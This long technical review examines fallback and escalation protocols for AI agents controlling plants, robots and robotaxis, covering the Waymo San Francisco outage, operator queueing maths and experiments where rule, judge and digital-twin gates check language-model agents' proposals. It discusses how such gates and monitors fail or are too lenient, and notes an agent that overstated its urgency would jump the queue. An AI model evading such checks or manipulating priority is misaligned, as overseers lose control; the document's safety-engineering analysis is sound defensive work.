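The fallback ladder in *ARC*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs, starts with securing the held object, presumably because a robot that moved away with a loose grip could drop it on someone. The robot then warns people nearby that it is about to move, and withdraws. Turning to a human comes fourth because the robot first has to get out of the way, and because *ARC* ties each robot's authorisation to one site where someone is responsible for it. A robot that gets out of trouble by luck, without following the ladder, still fails by *ARC*'s rules.

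This order assumes that the robot can safely let go or move away, which is wrong if it is supporting a patient. *ARC* requires live supervision whenever a robot physically assists someone, so a human is already watching when the fallback sequence begins.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* brings people in at the first step. Some of its triggers concern physical danger, but others concern who bears the harm, such as one group losing more than 1.2 times as much of its electricity demand as everyone else, or an accessibility service being down for more than 30 minutes in a day. Software can measure these, but deciding what is fair is a political judgement.

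Whenever a control agent pauses, a substitute must keep the city's services running, because a city can't brake to a stop as a vehicle can. During a power shortage, the substitute rotates power cuts between areas and spares clinics and lifts. In a community building, it maintains minimum temperatures and ventilation. At junctions, it gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle of the lights and buses priority on chosen routes.

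The substitute can be better than the automation by some measures. In a simulated power shortage, both cut 76.5 megawatt-hours, but the substitute cut 14.2 megawatt-hours from customers with medical or accessibility needs, compared with 49.7 under the automation, and cut more from everyone else. On a simulated street grid, the substitute reduced the median wait for pedestrians from 90 to 56 seconds but increased the average delay for vehicles by 6 seconds. The data are synthetic, so these figures only show what kind of trade-off to expect.

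The time limits stop a temporary substitute from becoming permanent unnoticed, but they also mean it may have to run for 30 days, which is much more demanding than a robot's safe stop. In a plant, a 4-hour pause that simply expired would in effect reset the agent automatically.

A plant needs a mixture of these approaches. Like a city, it has processes that must continue, so the fallback should first switch to a controller that keeps them steady. Like the service robot, it has a responsible person, but the call to that person can go out as soon as the fallback starts, because calling doesn't move any valves.

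### Does a second controller add more risk than it removes?

A fallback that keeps acting can itself fail, and so can the module that switches to it. The fallback might close a valve on a healthy process, whereas a simple hold leaves every valve where it is. Switching can also cause problems, as it did with Jäger and colleagues' two fallbacks.

Hobbs and colleagues say that a safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than the main controller because it doesn't have to meet performance goals, such as making the product cheaply or arriving on time. Engineers also don't have to verify it again when the main controller changes, which is useful if that controller is a language model that its developer updates often. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

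In May 2016, a simple automatic fallback recovered an F-16 over Arizona when its pilot could not. The student pilot had lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The manoeuvre took no account of the training exercise. Holding the controls where they were would have continued the dive.

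One rescue doesn't show how often such systems act wrongly. Verifying a fallback may also be much harder for a plant than for a small robot. Jäger and colleagues described their robot's position relative to its path with two numbers, yet verifying one fallback setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The work can grow very quickly with the number of variables. A simple grid with ten divisions per variable has 100 cells for two variables and 10 billion for ten. In a chemical plant, the practical fallback is therefore often the existing regulatory controllers with conservative setpoints. Engineers trust these controllers because they have been tested and used for a long time.

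*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* reports simulations in which a safety gate and fallback ladder reduced collisions but made the robot get stuck more often. Without any safeguard, the robot collided in 18% of 600 episodes and got stuck in 12%. With the gate and ladder, it collided in 4% and got stuck in 17%. Adding a learned model that ranked the permitted actions cut stalls to 9% and reduced collisions slightly further, to 3%.

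Whether a second controller is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the hold would have been. After four rejected proposals, a hold on the partly blocked tank led to a spill 13.5% of the time. If only one lockout in 100 happens during a blockage and the rest are false alarms on a steady tank, holding causes 1.35 spills per 1,000 lockouts. Even a fallback that always handles a blockage correctly is safer than the hold only if its own faults cause fewer spills than that. If every lockout happened during a blockage, the break-even point would be 135 spills per 1,000 lockouts. A plant with many false lockouts therefore needs a much more reliable fallback to justify replacing the hold.

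### When a hold is still the better choice

A hold suits processes that settle within their limits or drift very slowly. It also suits equipment where changing the output could cause harm, for example by moving a robot arm towards someone.

A hold can also be safer when the fallback depends on the instrument that failed. Suppose the tank is steady at 3 metres but its sensor reads 1 metre too low. A level controller would open the inlet to make up the apparent shortfall and fill the tank to the brim. A hold would keep the inflow and outflow balanced and the level at 3 metres.

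Outside the recoverable set, neither a hold nor the fallback offers a guarantee. The protective system may still be able to limit the damage, and the lockout should not block it.

A designer can also use a hold first and then a fallback. If the lockout starts with the partly blocked tank at 3.4 metres and rising by 0.05 metres a minute, the hold can last 8 minutes before the level reaches 3.8 metres. The decision module then lets the fallback close the inlet. Under the earlier assumption that operators take 6 minutes on average to respond, someone would respond within that time in about three cases out of four. If the tank's level were steady, it would never reach 3.8 metres, so a false lockout wouldn't move any valve.

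## Can a central operator take over in time?

A central operator who is free can usually answer one machine in time. Delays start when a single event makes hundreds of machines request help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights faster than its staff could answer, and some stood in the road while they waited.

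The earlier tank calculations assumed that operators respond in 6 minutes on average, no matter how many other machines need them. Whether that is realistic depends mostly on the queue, but also on what each machine sends and what kind of answer it needs.

### What an escalation has to contain

The operator who receives an escalation probably wasn't watching the machine, so the message has to supply everything needed for a decision. Suppose the partly blocked tank develops its fault at 14:00 and the lockout begins at 14:08. The message might contain the following:

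| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Current state | Level 3.4 metres, rising 0.05 metres a minute, inlet valve on hold |
| Rejected proposals, with reasons | Four proposals to open the outlet valve wider. The simulation predicted an overflow each time |
| Time to hazard | Overflow at 14:20 |
| Available actions | Reduce the inflow, send it to the spare vessel, or send someone to clear the outlet |
| If nobody answers | The fallback controller closes the inlet at 14:16 |

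The message should give the time to hazard as a clock time because the message may sit in a queue. An operator who opened it at 14:13 and read "12 minutes to overflow" would think the tank had until 14:25, even though the 12 minutes started when the message was sent. The software should also refresh the state and recheck the available actions when the operator opens the message, since the spare vessel may have filled up.

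An operator who can see the rejected proposals can avoid repeating them and may be able to tell what went wrong. Four quite different proposals that fail the same check suggest a problem with the check or a sensor, while four versions of one bad idea suggest a problem with the agent.

The last row helps an operator who has two urgent messages. If the tank has a fallback and the other machine doesn't, the operator can safely leave the tank until later.

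Robotaxi companies already send some of this information. In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Motional's vehicles send a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Zoox's staff can see what the vehicle detects and what it plans to do. None of the seven companies described sending a deadline.

### Advice, approval and direct control

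An operator who advises supplies information or a suggestion, and the machine decides whether to use it. An operator who approves permits an action that the machine has proposed but won't take on its own. Under direct remote control, the operator moves the machine.

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, lets its staff only advise the vehicle. May Mobility's staff can also approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's normal permissions, although the vehicle still checks that each one is safe. Tesla's staff can drive the car directly as a last resort, but they can take over only when it is stopped or nearly stopped, and can drive it at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 had used it only in training.

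For a fallback protocol, the type of operator help matters mainly because it determines what the machine can do if no one answers. A machine that needs approval has to wait, but one that has asked for advice can carry on. Waymo told Markey in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Direct control is the most demanding because it requires a continuous connection and one operator's full attention.

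The same request can be for advice in one situation and for approval in another. If a car won't cross a junction until someone replies, it is in practice waiting for approval, even though Waymo calls its service advice.

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* disputes this with a case from the US National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. A safety gate should therefore check an operator's commands too, except for a plain stop. But if the gate is too strict, it may refuse everything the operator suggests, and the escalation achieves nothing.

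### How quickly do people take over?

Most measurements of takeover time come from drivers in automated cars. In a simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control on a motorway when there was no emergency. They were slower on average when they had been reading than when they had been watching the road.

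Remote staff start with less knowledge than those drivers. Waymo's agents wait in a pool instead of monitoring particular cars, and the system assigns them a request from a car they may never have seen. The company puts the average time from request to reply at "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's review. It hasn't published the slowest few percent of response times, which matter more for a hold.

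Much of the public argument has been about network delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff collected averages of 100 to 300 milliseconds from other companies, and a worst case of 500. They cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent threshold for remote advice. For a stationary machine waiting for approval, these delays are tiny compared with the wait in even a short queue.

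Process operators face a similar problem in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. EEMUA's alarm guide treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator, and ten in the ten minutes after an upset as roughly the manageable limit. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators who had spent the morning trying to steady the plant after an electrical storm received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. For each operator, that was more than a hundred times the guide's acceptable average.

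Lockouts are most likely during the kind of disturbance that sets off hundreds of alarms, so an escalation could appear as just another line in the alarm list. Escalations should therefore have their own place on the operator's screen, and each cause should produce only one escalation, however many alarms it sets off.

### Ten operators and a thousand machines

Suppose 1,000 machines each send 0.3 help requests an hour, and each request takes an operator one minute on average. That makes 300 requests an hour, while ten operators can handle 600. If the requests arrive independently and the handling times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that all ten operators are busy is about 3.6%, according to Erlang C, a standard queueing formula. Requests that have to wait spend about 12 seconds in the queue on average.

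Now an event triples the requests to 900 an hour. The operators can still handle only 600, so after an hour 300 machines are waiting. Ten operators clear ten requests a minute, so the last machine in the queue will wait about 30 minutes.

If requests then return to their normal rate, the queue takes another hour to clear. Over the two hours, 1,200 machines send requests and wait 15 minutes on average.

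This assumes that requests keep arriving at 900 an hour. If a machine makes no further requests while it waits, the queue reaches about 200 after an hour, and the last machine to join it waits about 20 minutes. But stopped vehicles can block others, which then ask for help too.

A manager could not foresee this from ordinary records, because a power cut gives every machine in the area the same problem at the same time. When requests are independent, the hourly total has a standard deviation of about 17, the square root of 300. A total of 900 would then essentially never occur by chance, so ten operators look like plenty.

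A bigger fleet makes the error worse. With 10,000 machines and 3,000 requests an hour, random variations largely cancel out, so about 64 operators can keep the share of requests that wait near 3.6%. Staffing the centre this way would save the company 36 salaries compared with multiplying the original ten operators by ten. But if an event tripled the requests to 9,000 an hour, they would far exceed the operators' capacity of 3,840. After an hour, the last machine in the queue would face a wait of about 80 minutes, compared with 30 in the smaller fleet.

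Staffing the original fleet for the tripled request rate would take about 23 operators. They would be busy less than a quarter of the time on a normal day, and an event that multiplied requests by five would still overwhelm them.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Smart Cities Dive reported that, according to the utility PG&E, the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, when roughly 130,000 customers had lost power.

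Waymo (2026) described its part in a filing to the state commission that authorises paid rides in driverless cars. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with the emergency, fire and police departments. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights fail |
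| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance gets a call. A stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters get a call to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
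| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go and waits at the junction for a reply. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes the check as effective in smaller outages. During a larger outage one Saturday, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the surge in requests created a backlog.

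Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the state's definition of a stoppage, which is at least two minutes during which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had causes other than dark traffic lights, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

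The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks its records miss many incidents because its staff were too busy to write them down. It also acknowledges it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

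Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Between about 3 and 8 pm, they also made 31 calls to the hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services. These lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The delays made it harder for dispatchers to tell Waymo which cars to move first.

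Suspending the service at 5:55 pm stopped new trips, but the cars already on the street still had to get out of the way. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads.

### What the critics said

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the problems began. The times at least partly support his view. The example queue grows by five machines a minute, so waiting 55 minutes after the surge began would have left 275 machines in line.

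Other specialists suspected at first that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In its accounts, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention a lost connection. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, said power cuts are too common in California to count as an unusual case.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered several explanations, which he labelled as speculation. One was that the company sorted and reassigned requests poorly, which can make delays grow faster than the shortage of staff alone would explain. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

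Smith has also argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Without one, a car could pause in a live traffic lane when a human driver wouldn't and still count as having reached that condition.

### What Waymo and the regulators did next

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It could also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At the March hearing, the company apologised and said that it had trained more hotline staff and created a way to prioritise problems.

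These changes address the right problem, since they treat the blackout as one event instead of hundreds of separate questions. But Waymo gave no results from a later outage, so it is unknown how well the changes work. With fewer confirmations, the cars also make more decisions at dark junctions without an operator's confirmation.

Staffing is harder to assess. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At a minute per request, 70 people could answer 4,200 requests an hour. Capacity for any one kind of request may be much lower, because the system sends each request only to agents certified for it. The staffing figure also dates from February 2026, so the number on duty on the day of the power cut may have been different. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say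 how long its cars had blocked traffic.

None of the seven companies would tell Senator Markey how often their staff step in. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate how large an event each company could handle. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that he asked the federal road safety agency to investigate.

San Francisco asked the state to require joint exercises, the release of data on stoppages, and emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. In response to the state's questions, Waymo said the power cut raised no issue that required new rules.

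In August 2026, state officials approved Waymo's expansion to more of California (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's public transport agency had objected, citing the December power cut and the risk that stopped cars would block its trams. The officials had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, but they ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because another state agency handles road safety and a separate proceeding, still open, covered wider policy. The approval therefore isn't a finding that Waymo could now handle a similar power cut.

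### Wuhan and an earlier warning

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, and officials and Apollo Go staff went to the scene, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

A traffic officer said at least 100 robotaxis were affected, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. The doors could open, but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

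The police statement didn't explain what had failed. A Chinese column published in July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made them stop where they were, but it cites no source, so the cause remains unconfirmed. Bloomberg reported in April that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles and that Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*.

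In a smaller, earlier incident on 8 June 2025, San Francisco asked driverless-car companies to avoid certain areas during an emergency. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message, according to SFMTA.

### When the connection fails

A lost connection is worse than a long queue in one respect, because extra staff can't help. Having several control centres can protect a company if one fails. Waymo has four and moves work between them automatically. But if the mobile network fails in a city, all four lose contact with the cars there.

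If remote help is unavailable, the vehicle has to manage alone. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers for any reason, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection drops while someone is helping them. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Markey's staff object that this assumes a car can get off the road without the guidance it requested.

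A full queue can leave a machine in a worse position than a broken connection. Waymo says a car that loses contact looks for somewhere to pull over, but on 20 December, cars that were still waiting for an answer stayed at the junction. The two cases are hard for the machine to distinguish, because in both it has sent a request and received no reply.

The control centre can help by acknowledging each request at once and sending an expected wait. If the expected wait is 20 minutes, a car can start looking for a parking space, and a plant can switch to its fallback controller early. If no acknowledgement arrives within a few seconds, the machine can treat the connection as failed and do the same.

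The operator also needs to know that contact has been lost. If a screen keeps showing the last level or camera image without showing how old it is, the operator could approve an action that is no longer safe.

### How to shorten the queue

**Priority by time to hazard.** In the example, 900 requests arrive each hour. Suppose 90 of them come from machines with less than five minutes to hazard. If the operators answer requests in order of arrival, these machines soon wait longer than the time they have left. If the operators answer them first, they wait about 7 seconds on average. The other machines wait only slightly longer than before. After an hour, the last in line waits about 35 minutes instead of 30.

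The ranking also has to cover danger to other people. A robotaxi stopped at a junction may be in little danger while it holds up an ambulance. A message from the emergency services should therefore raise that car's priority, which requires a staffed hotline. The agent shouldn't set its own priority, because an agent that overstates its urgency would move other machines down the queue.

Of the 900 requests an hour, 600 are extra and all have the same cause. An operator who answers those 600 with one instruction for the whole area brings the load back to 300 an hour.

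An automatic alert can detect the common cause quickly, because the centre normally receives about 25 requests in five minutes, give or take 5, and receives 75 at the tripled rate. If the group instruction goes out ten minutes after the event begins, about 50 machines are waiting. The instruction releases roughly 33 of them, and the operators clear the other 17 within about four minutes.

A mistake in a group instruction affects every machine that receives it. Group instructions should therefore cover a defined area and expire after a set time, and each machine should still check its own surroundings before acting. For example, an operator could reasonably tell every machine in a district to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but shouldn't tell them all to cross now.

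A company can also reduce the number of machines that might need help. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This works best early, while most cars can still finish their trips and park.

If each machine stops waiting for an operator after five minutes and carries out a default action, the example queue levels off at about 75 machines instead of growing by 300 an hour. A third of the requests then end in the default action, so it has to be one the designers would accept hundreds of times in one evening. In the tank example, the default action is for the fallback controller to close the inlet at 14:16.

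The default for a car is harder to choose. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a junction, but in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. The car should therefore check that it is safe to move before pulling over. If it can't tell, it should stay where it is, and its request should go to the front of the operator's queue.

Timeouts can also cause a new surge. If a power cut stops 200 cars within a minute, their five-minute limits will also expire within a minute of each other, and the cars may all look for space on the same few streets. Varying the limit between four and six minutes would spread out their movements a little. The control centre would do better to assign parking areas in advance and store them in each car in case the network fails.

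## What do experiments with language-model agents show?

In simulation, language-model agents can keep a faulty plant running much more often than its ordinary controllers can alone. Checking the agents' proposals greatly reduces plant stops for some models but has little effect for others. There is much less evidence on what should happen once an agent has run out of attempts.

The most detailed results come from Vyas and Mercangöz, who tested four models in their simulated acetone plant. Two other studies cover refusals on real equipment and handovers to humans in engineering design.

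### Twenty faults in the acetone plant

The 20 test scenarios combine ten kinds of fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a biased pressure sensor. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two, and three have three. Vyas and Mercangöz first ran each scenario without an agent to see how long the plant would last. The plant stopped in 18 of them. The quickest stop came less than 7 minutes after the failure of the reflux pump, which returns condensed liquid to the top of the column. The slowest took just over three hours.

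In the tests with agents, the faults in each of those 18 scenarios stayed active until at least 10 minutes after the time of the stop. Waiting for the faults to clear would therefore end in a stop, so an agent had to act to prevent it.

The 18 stops also show what would be lost if an agent lockout began before the agent had changed anything. The loops and interlocks would behave exactly as they do without an agent. The loops can't start a standby pump, for example, so a human or an agent must.

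On Rosenthal's simulated distillation column, an agent that worked directly on top of the ordinary control loops kept the column operable in all 50 test cases, but it did worse than the loops alone under every kind of disturbance. Locking that agent out during a disturbance, with the loops as the fallback, would probably have helped.

### Five ways to check a proposal

At each decision, the agent in the acetone plant receives the current readings, a ranked list of likely faults and a summary of the options. It then proposes up to three commands. All five set-ups reject commands that are malformed or out of range, and four add another check.

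| Set-up | Further check | After four failed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| No validation | None | No special fallback |
| Language-model judge | A second call to the same model must approve the proposal | No new command |
| Digital twin | A 30-minute simulation must predict a full recovery | The best predicted mitigation, if it improves on doing nothing |
| Rule-based gates | Evidence, hazard, authority and procedure must be in order | No new command |
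| Rule-based gates with simulation | The same, plus the test of remaining safety margin | No new command |

For the digital twin, a full recovery means that the abnormal readings return to acceptable values and stay there for at least 2 minutes, without crossing a protective limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm. If no proposal achieves this, the software ranks proposals that avoid a plant stop above those that don't, and later stops above earlier ones. The agent decides again 10 minutes later. This fallback can therefore use an action that only gives the agent more time, unlike the gates with simulation.

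The four models were GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, all small by current standards. All four ran on an event-driven schedule, in which the agent decided once per fault and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. GPT-5 nano also ran on a repeated schedule, in which it could decide again every 5 minutes while the fault was still detectable.

### How often the plant stopped

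The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, compared with 18 without an agent.

| Model and schedule | No validation | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
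| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Vyas and Mercangöz also report savings in dollars, but these depend mostly on the number of stops, because an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop makes up about 90% of the loss without an agent.

Even without validation, the agents cut the number of stops from 18 to between 7 and 13. Most set-ups failed in the same seven scenarios, which probably explains why so many entries in the table are 7. In four of these scenarios the condenser lost its cooling, and in the other three a drum leaked.

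The checks helped GPT-5 nano most on the repeated schedule, possibly because acting every 5 minutes gives an agent more chances to do harm. But the two schedules also used different methods to diagnose faults and explain rejections, so the comparison isn't controlled.

The language-model judge worsened results for GPT-5 nano on the repeated schedule and for Llama. With GPT-5 nano, the judge approved some proposals that preceded a stop and rejected others that could have helped. A judge that is the same model as the agent may also make the same mistakes.

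Llama 3.2 3B improved the most, from 13 stops to 7 with the rule-based gates. When a single pump failed, Llama without validation did nothing in any of the four scenarios. With the gates, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes of the fault. The gates can't have helped here by blocking bad commands, because Llama had issued none. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the record the agent had to fill in, and the feedback on it, guided the model towards a usable command.

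Each combination ran only once per scenario, so small differences mean little. GPT-5 nano's drop from 9 stops to 5 could come from four scenarios with different outcomes. If chance alone decided which set-up stopped in each of those scenarios, all four differences would go in the same direction one time in eight. For Llama's drop from 13 to 7, the equivalent chance is one in 32.

On the repeated schedule, the set-up with the digital twin tied for the fewest stops, even though the twin accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions. A protocol that locked the agent out at the first rejection would have ended nearly every decision before the agent could help. The rule-based gates often rejected proposals because of errors in the record, such as procedure steps in the wrong order or citations of evidence that wasn't in the trusted log. Such errors, like malformed commands, belong on a separate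 counter.

The gates can also be too lenient. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted 20 proposals designed to be inadmissible, and the gates blocked only 12.

### A leak that the agent made worse

In the drum-leak scenario, the leak starts at minute 10, and without an agent the plant stops at about minute 46. With GPT-5 nano and no validation, the plant stopped at about minute 23, because the agent lowered the setpoint for the drum's level during the leak and the level loop drew off more product.

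The command was well formed and within the permitted range. When the digital twin checked the same model's proposals, the chosen action was to reduce the production rate and raise the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The plant controls that temperature by returning liquid from the drum to the column, so a higher setpoint draws less liquid from the drum. The liquid in the drum lasted until the leak ended.

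A lockout after the mistake would have left the new setpoint in force unless it also restored the old one or switched to a better one.

An agent's changes can cause trouble even after the original fault clears. In another scenario, the reactor's hydrogen vent slowly lost capacity. The unvalidated agent and the one with a judge both repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint. Their plants stopped when the drum in the distillation section ran low, at about minutes 237 and 246, roughly 50 to 60 minutes after the vent recovered. A rule that ended a lockout as soon as the original fault cleared could therefore return control while the plant was still unstable.

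Giving the models more information did not reliably prevent such errors. Vyas and Mercangöz reran six scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed, adding details such as loop descriptions or an operating manual to the instructions. In several of these trials, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed sending more liquid back to the column while the drum was draining.

### When escalation was the only admissible answer

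The condenser turns vapour from the top of the column into liquid. In four scenarios, its cooling effectiveness falls to 20% of normal. The cooling-water valve is normally about 60% open, so opening it fully multiplies the cooling by about 1.7, which at the same temperatures is only a third of the normal cooling. Vapour builds up and raises the pressure, while the drum receives too little liquid.

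In a separate offline analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz searched for a single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. The candidates included starting standby pumps, changing the production rate, using emergency cooling and changing the column's temperature setpoints. None worked in these four scenarios, so escalation was the only admissible answer. A combination of actions might have worked, but Vyas and Mercangöz tested only one action at a time.

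An operator called as soon as the monitoring software confirmed a fault would have about 8 to 12 minutes to begin a controlled shutdown. Without an agent, the four scenarios reach a stop 9 to 13 minutes after the first fault, and in a separate test the software took 1.5 minutes to confirm a loss of condenser cooling. If response times follow the exponential model with an average of 6 minutes, between 14% and 27% of responses would come too late.

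An agent that spent time on proposals that could not work would leave the operator even less time. Mistral 7B with the digital twin took almost 7 minutes per decision on average, which would leave the operator only 1 to 5 minutes. A protocol should therefore send known unrecoverable faults straight to an operator instead of waiting for four rejections.

The runs with live agents didn't test this, because the agents had no command for calling a human.

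### What the paused clock leaves out

The simulation pauses during decisions, so retries add no process time, but Vyas and Mercangöz recorded how long each decision took. The table shows the averages in seconds on the event-driven schedule.

| Model | No validation | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 20 | 118 | 28 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66 | 96 | 336 | 219 | 398 |
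| Mistral 7B | 76 | 66 | 405 | 196 | 361 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 138 | 164 | 109 | 90 | 191 |

These delays matter most when the reflux pump fails, because the plant stops less than 7 minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took 2 minutes to confirm this fault, which leaves about 290 seconds to respond. Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B take longer than that on average whenever they use a simulation check, so on a live plant they would probably have started the standby pump too late.

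Faster hardware would reduce the delay for the three open models, which ran locally. But for GPT-5 nano with the digital twin, most of the delay came from simulating the plant rather than from the language model. The simulation took about 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions.

Checks that use a large model can be slow too. In initial tests for *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robots, a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and each task needed ten or more checks. That adds over 3 minutes to a task even if every check passes.

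The simulation checks also benefited from a digital twin that copied the plant exactly, with the same equations and the same starting state, including any active faults. A real plant's model would have errors, and its engineers might not know which fault was active, so the gate would reject some good proposals and accept some bad ones that the exact copy classified correctly.

### Why the results don't isolate the fallback

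On the repeated schedule, GPT-5 nano had 5 stops with the digital twin, whose fallback applies the best available mitigation, and 5 or 6 with the rule-based gates, whose fallback sends no new command. If read as a test of the two fallbacks, this comparison might suggest that the choice between them hardly matters.

The set-ups differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion. They accept proposals on different grounds and give the agent different feedback. The rule-based gates also require a detailed record and use a language model to plan the response. A good fallback could therefore hide the effects of a poor gate, or the reverse. The stop counts also don't show how often each set-up reached its fallback.

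Researchers would have to keep the agent, the gate and the feedback the same and change only what happens after the fourth rejection to isolate the fallback's effect. Rosenthal similarly separated the value of a gate from that of the agent by running the same scenarios with ordinary loops, a conventional predictive controller, an agent, and an agent with a gate. In one failure, the agent abandoned the product specification, and the gate contained the problem but did not bring the column back to normal. Something else is therefore needed to restore production when a gate only prevents harm.

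### Refusals in a real dry room

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, as in an industrial dry room, and several research groups use it daily.

Every command went through a safety layer with fixed rules. The layer checked whether the run allowed changes to the setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed something. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. After sending an accepted value, it read the setpoint back and recorded the result.

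The agents had to raise either the dew point of the air leaving the chamber or the chamber's temperature. They knew the goal but not which setpoint they could use or how far they could change it, so they had to learn the limits from refusals. They reached the target range in 12 of 14 runs. The safety layer refused 25 of their 61 commands, for these reasons:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
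| The run did not allow changes to that setpoint | 15 |
| The total change would be too large | 9 |
| The single step was too large | 1 |

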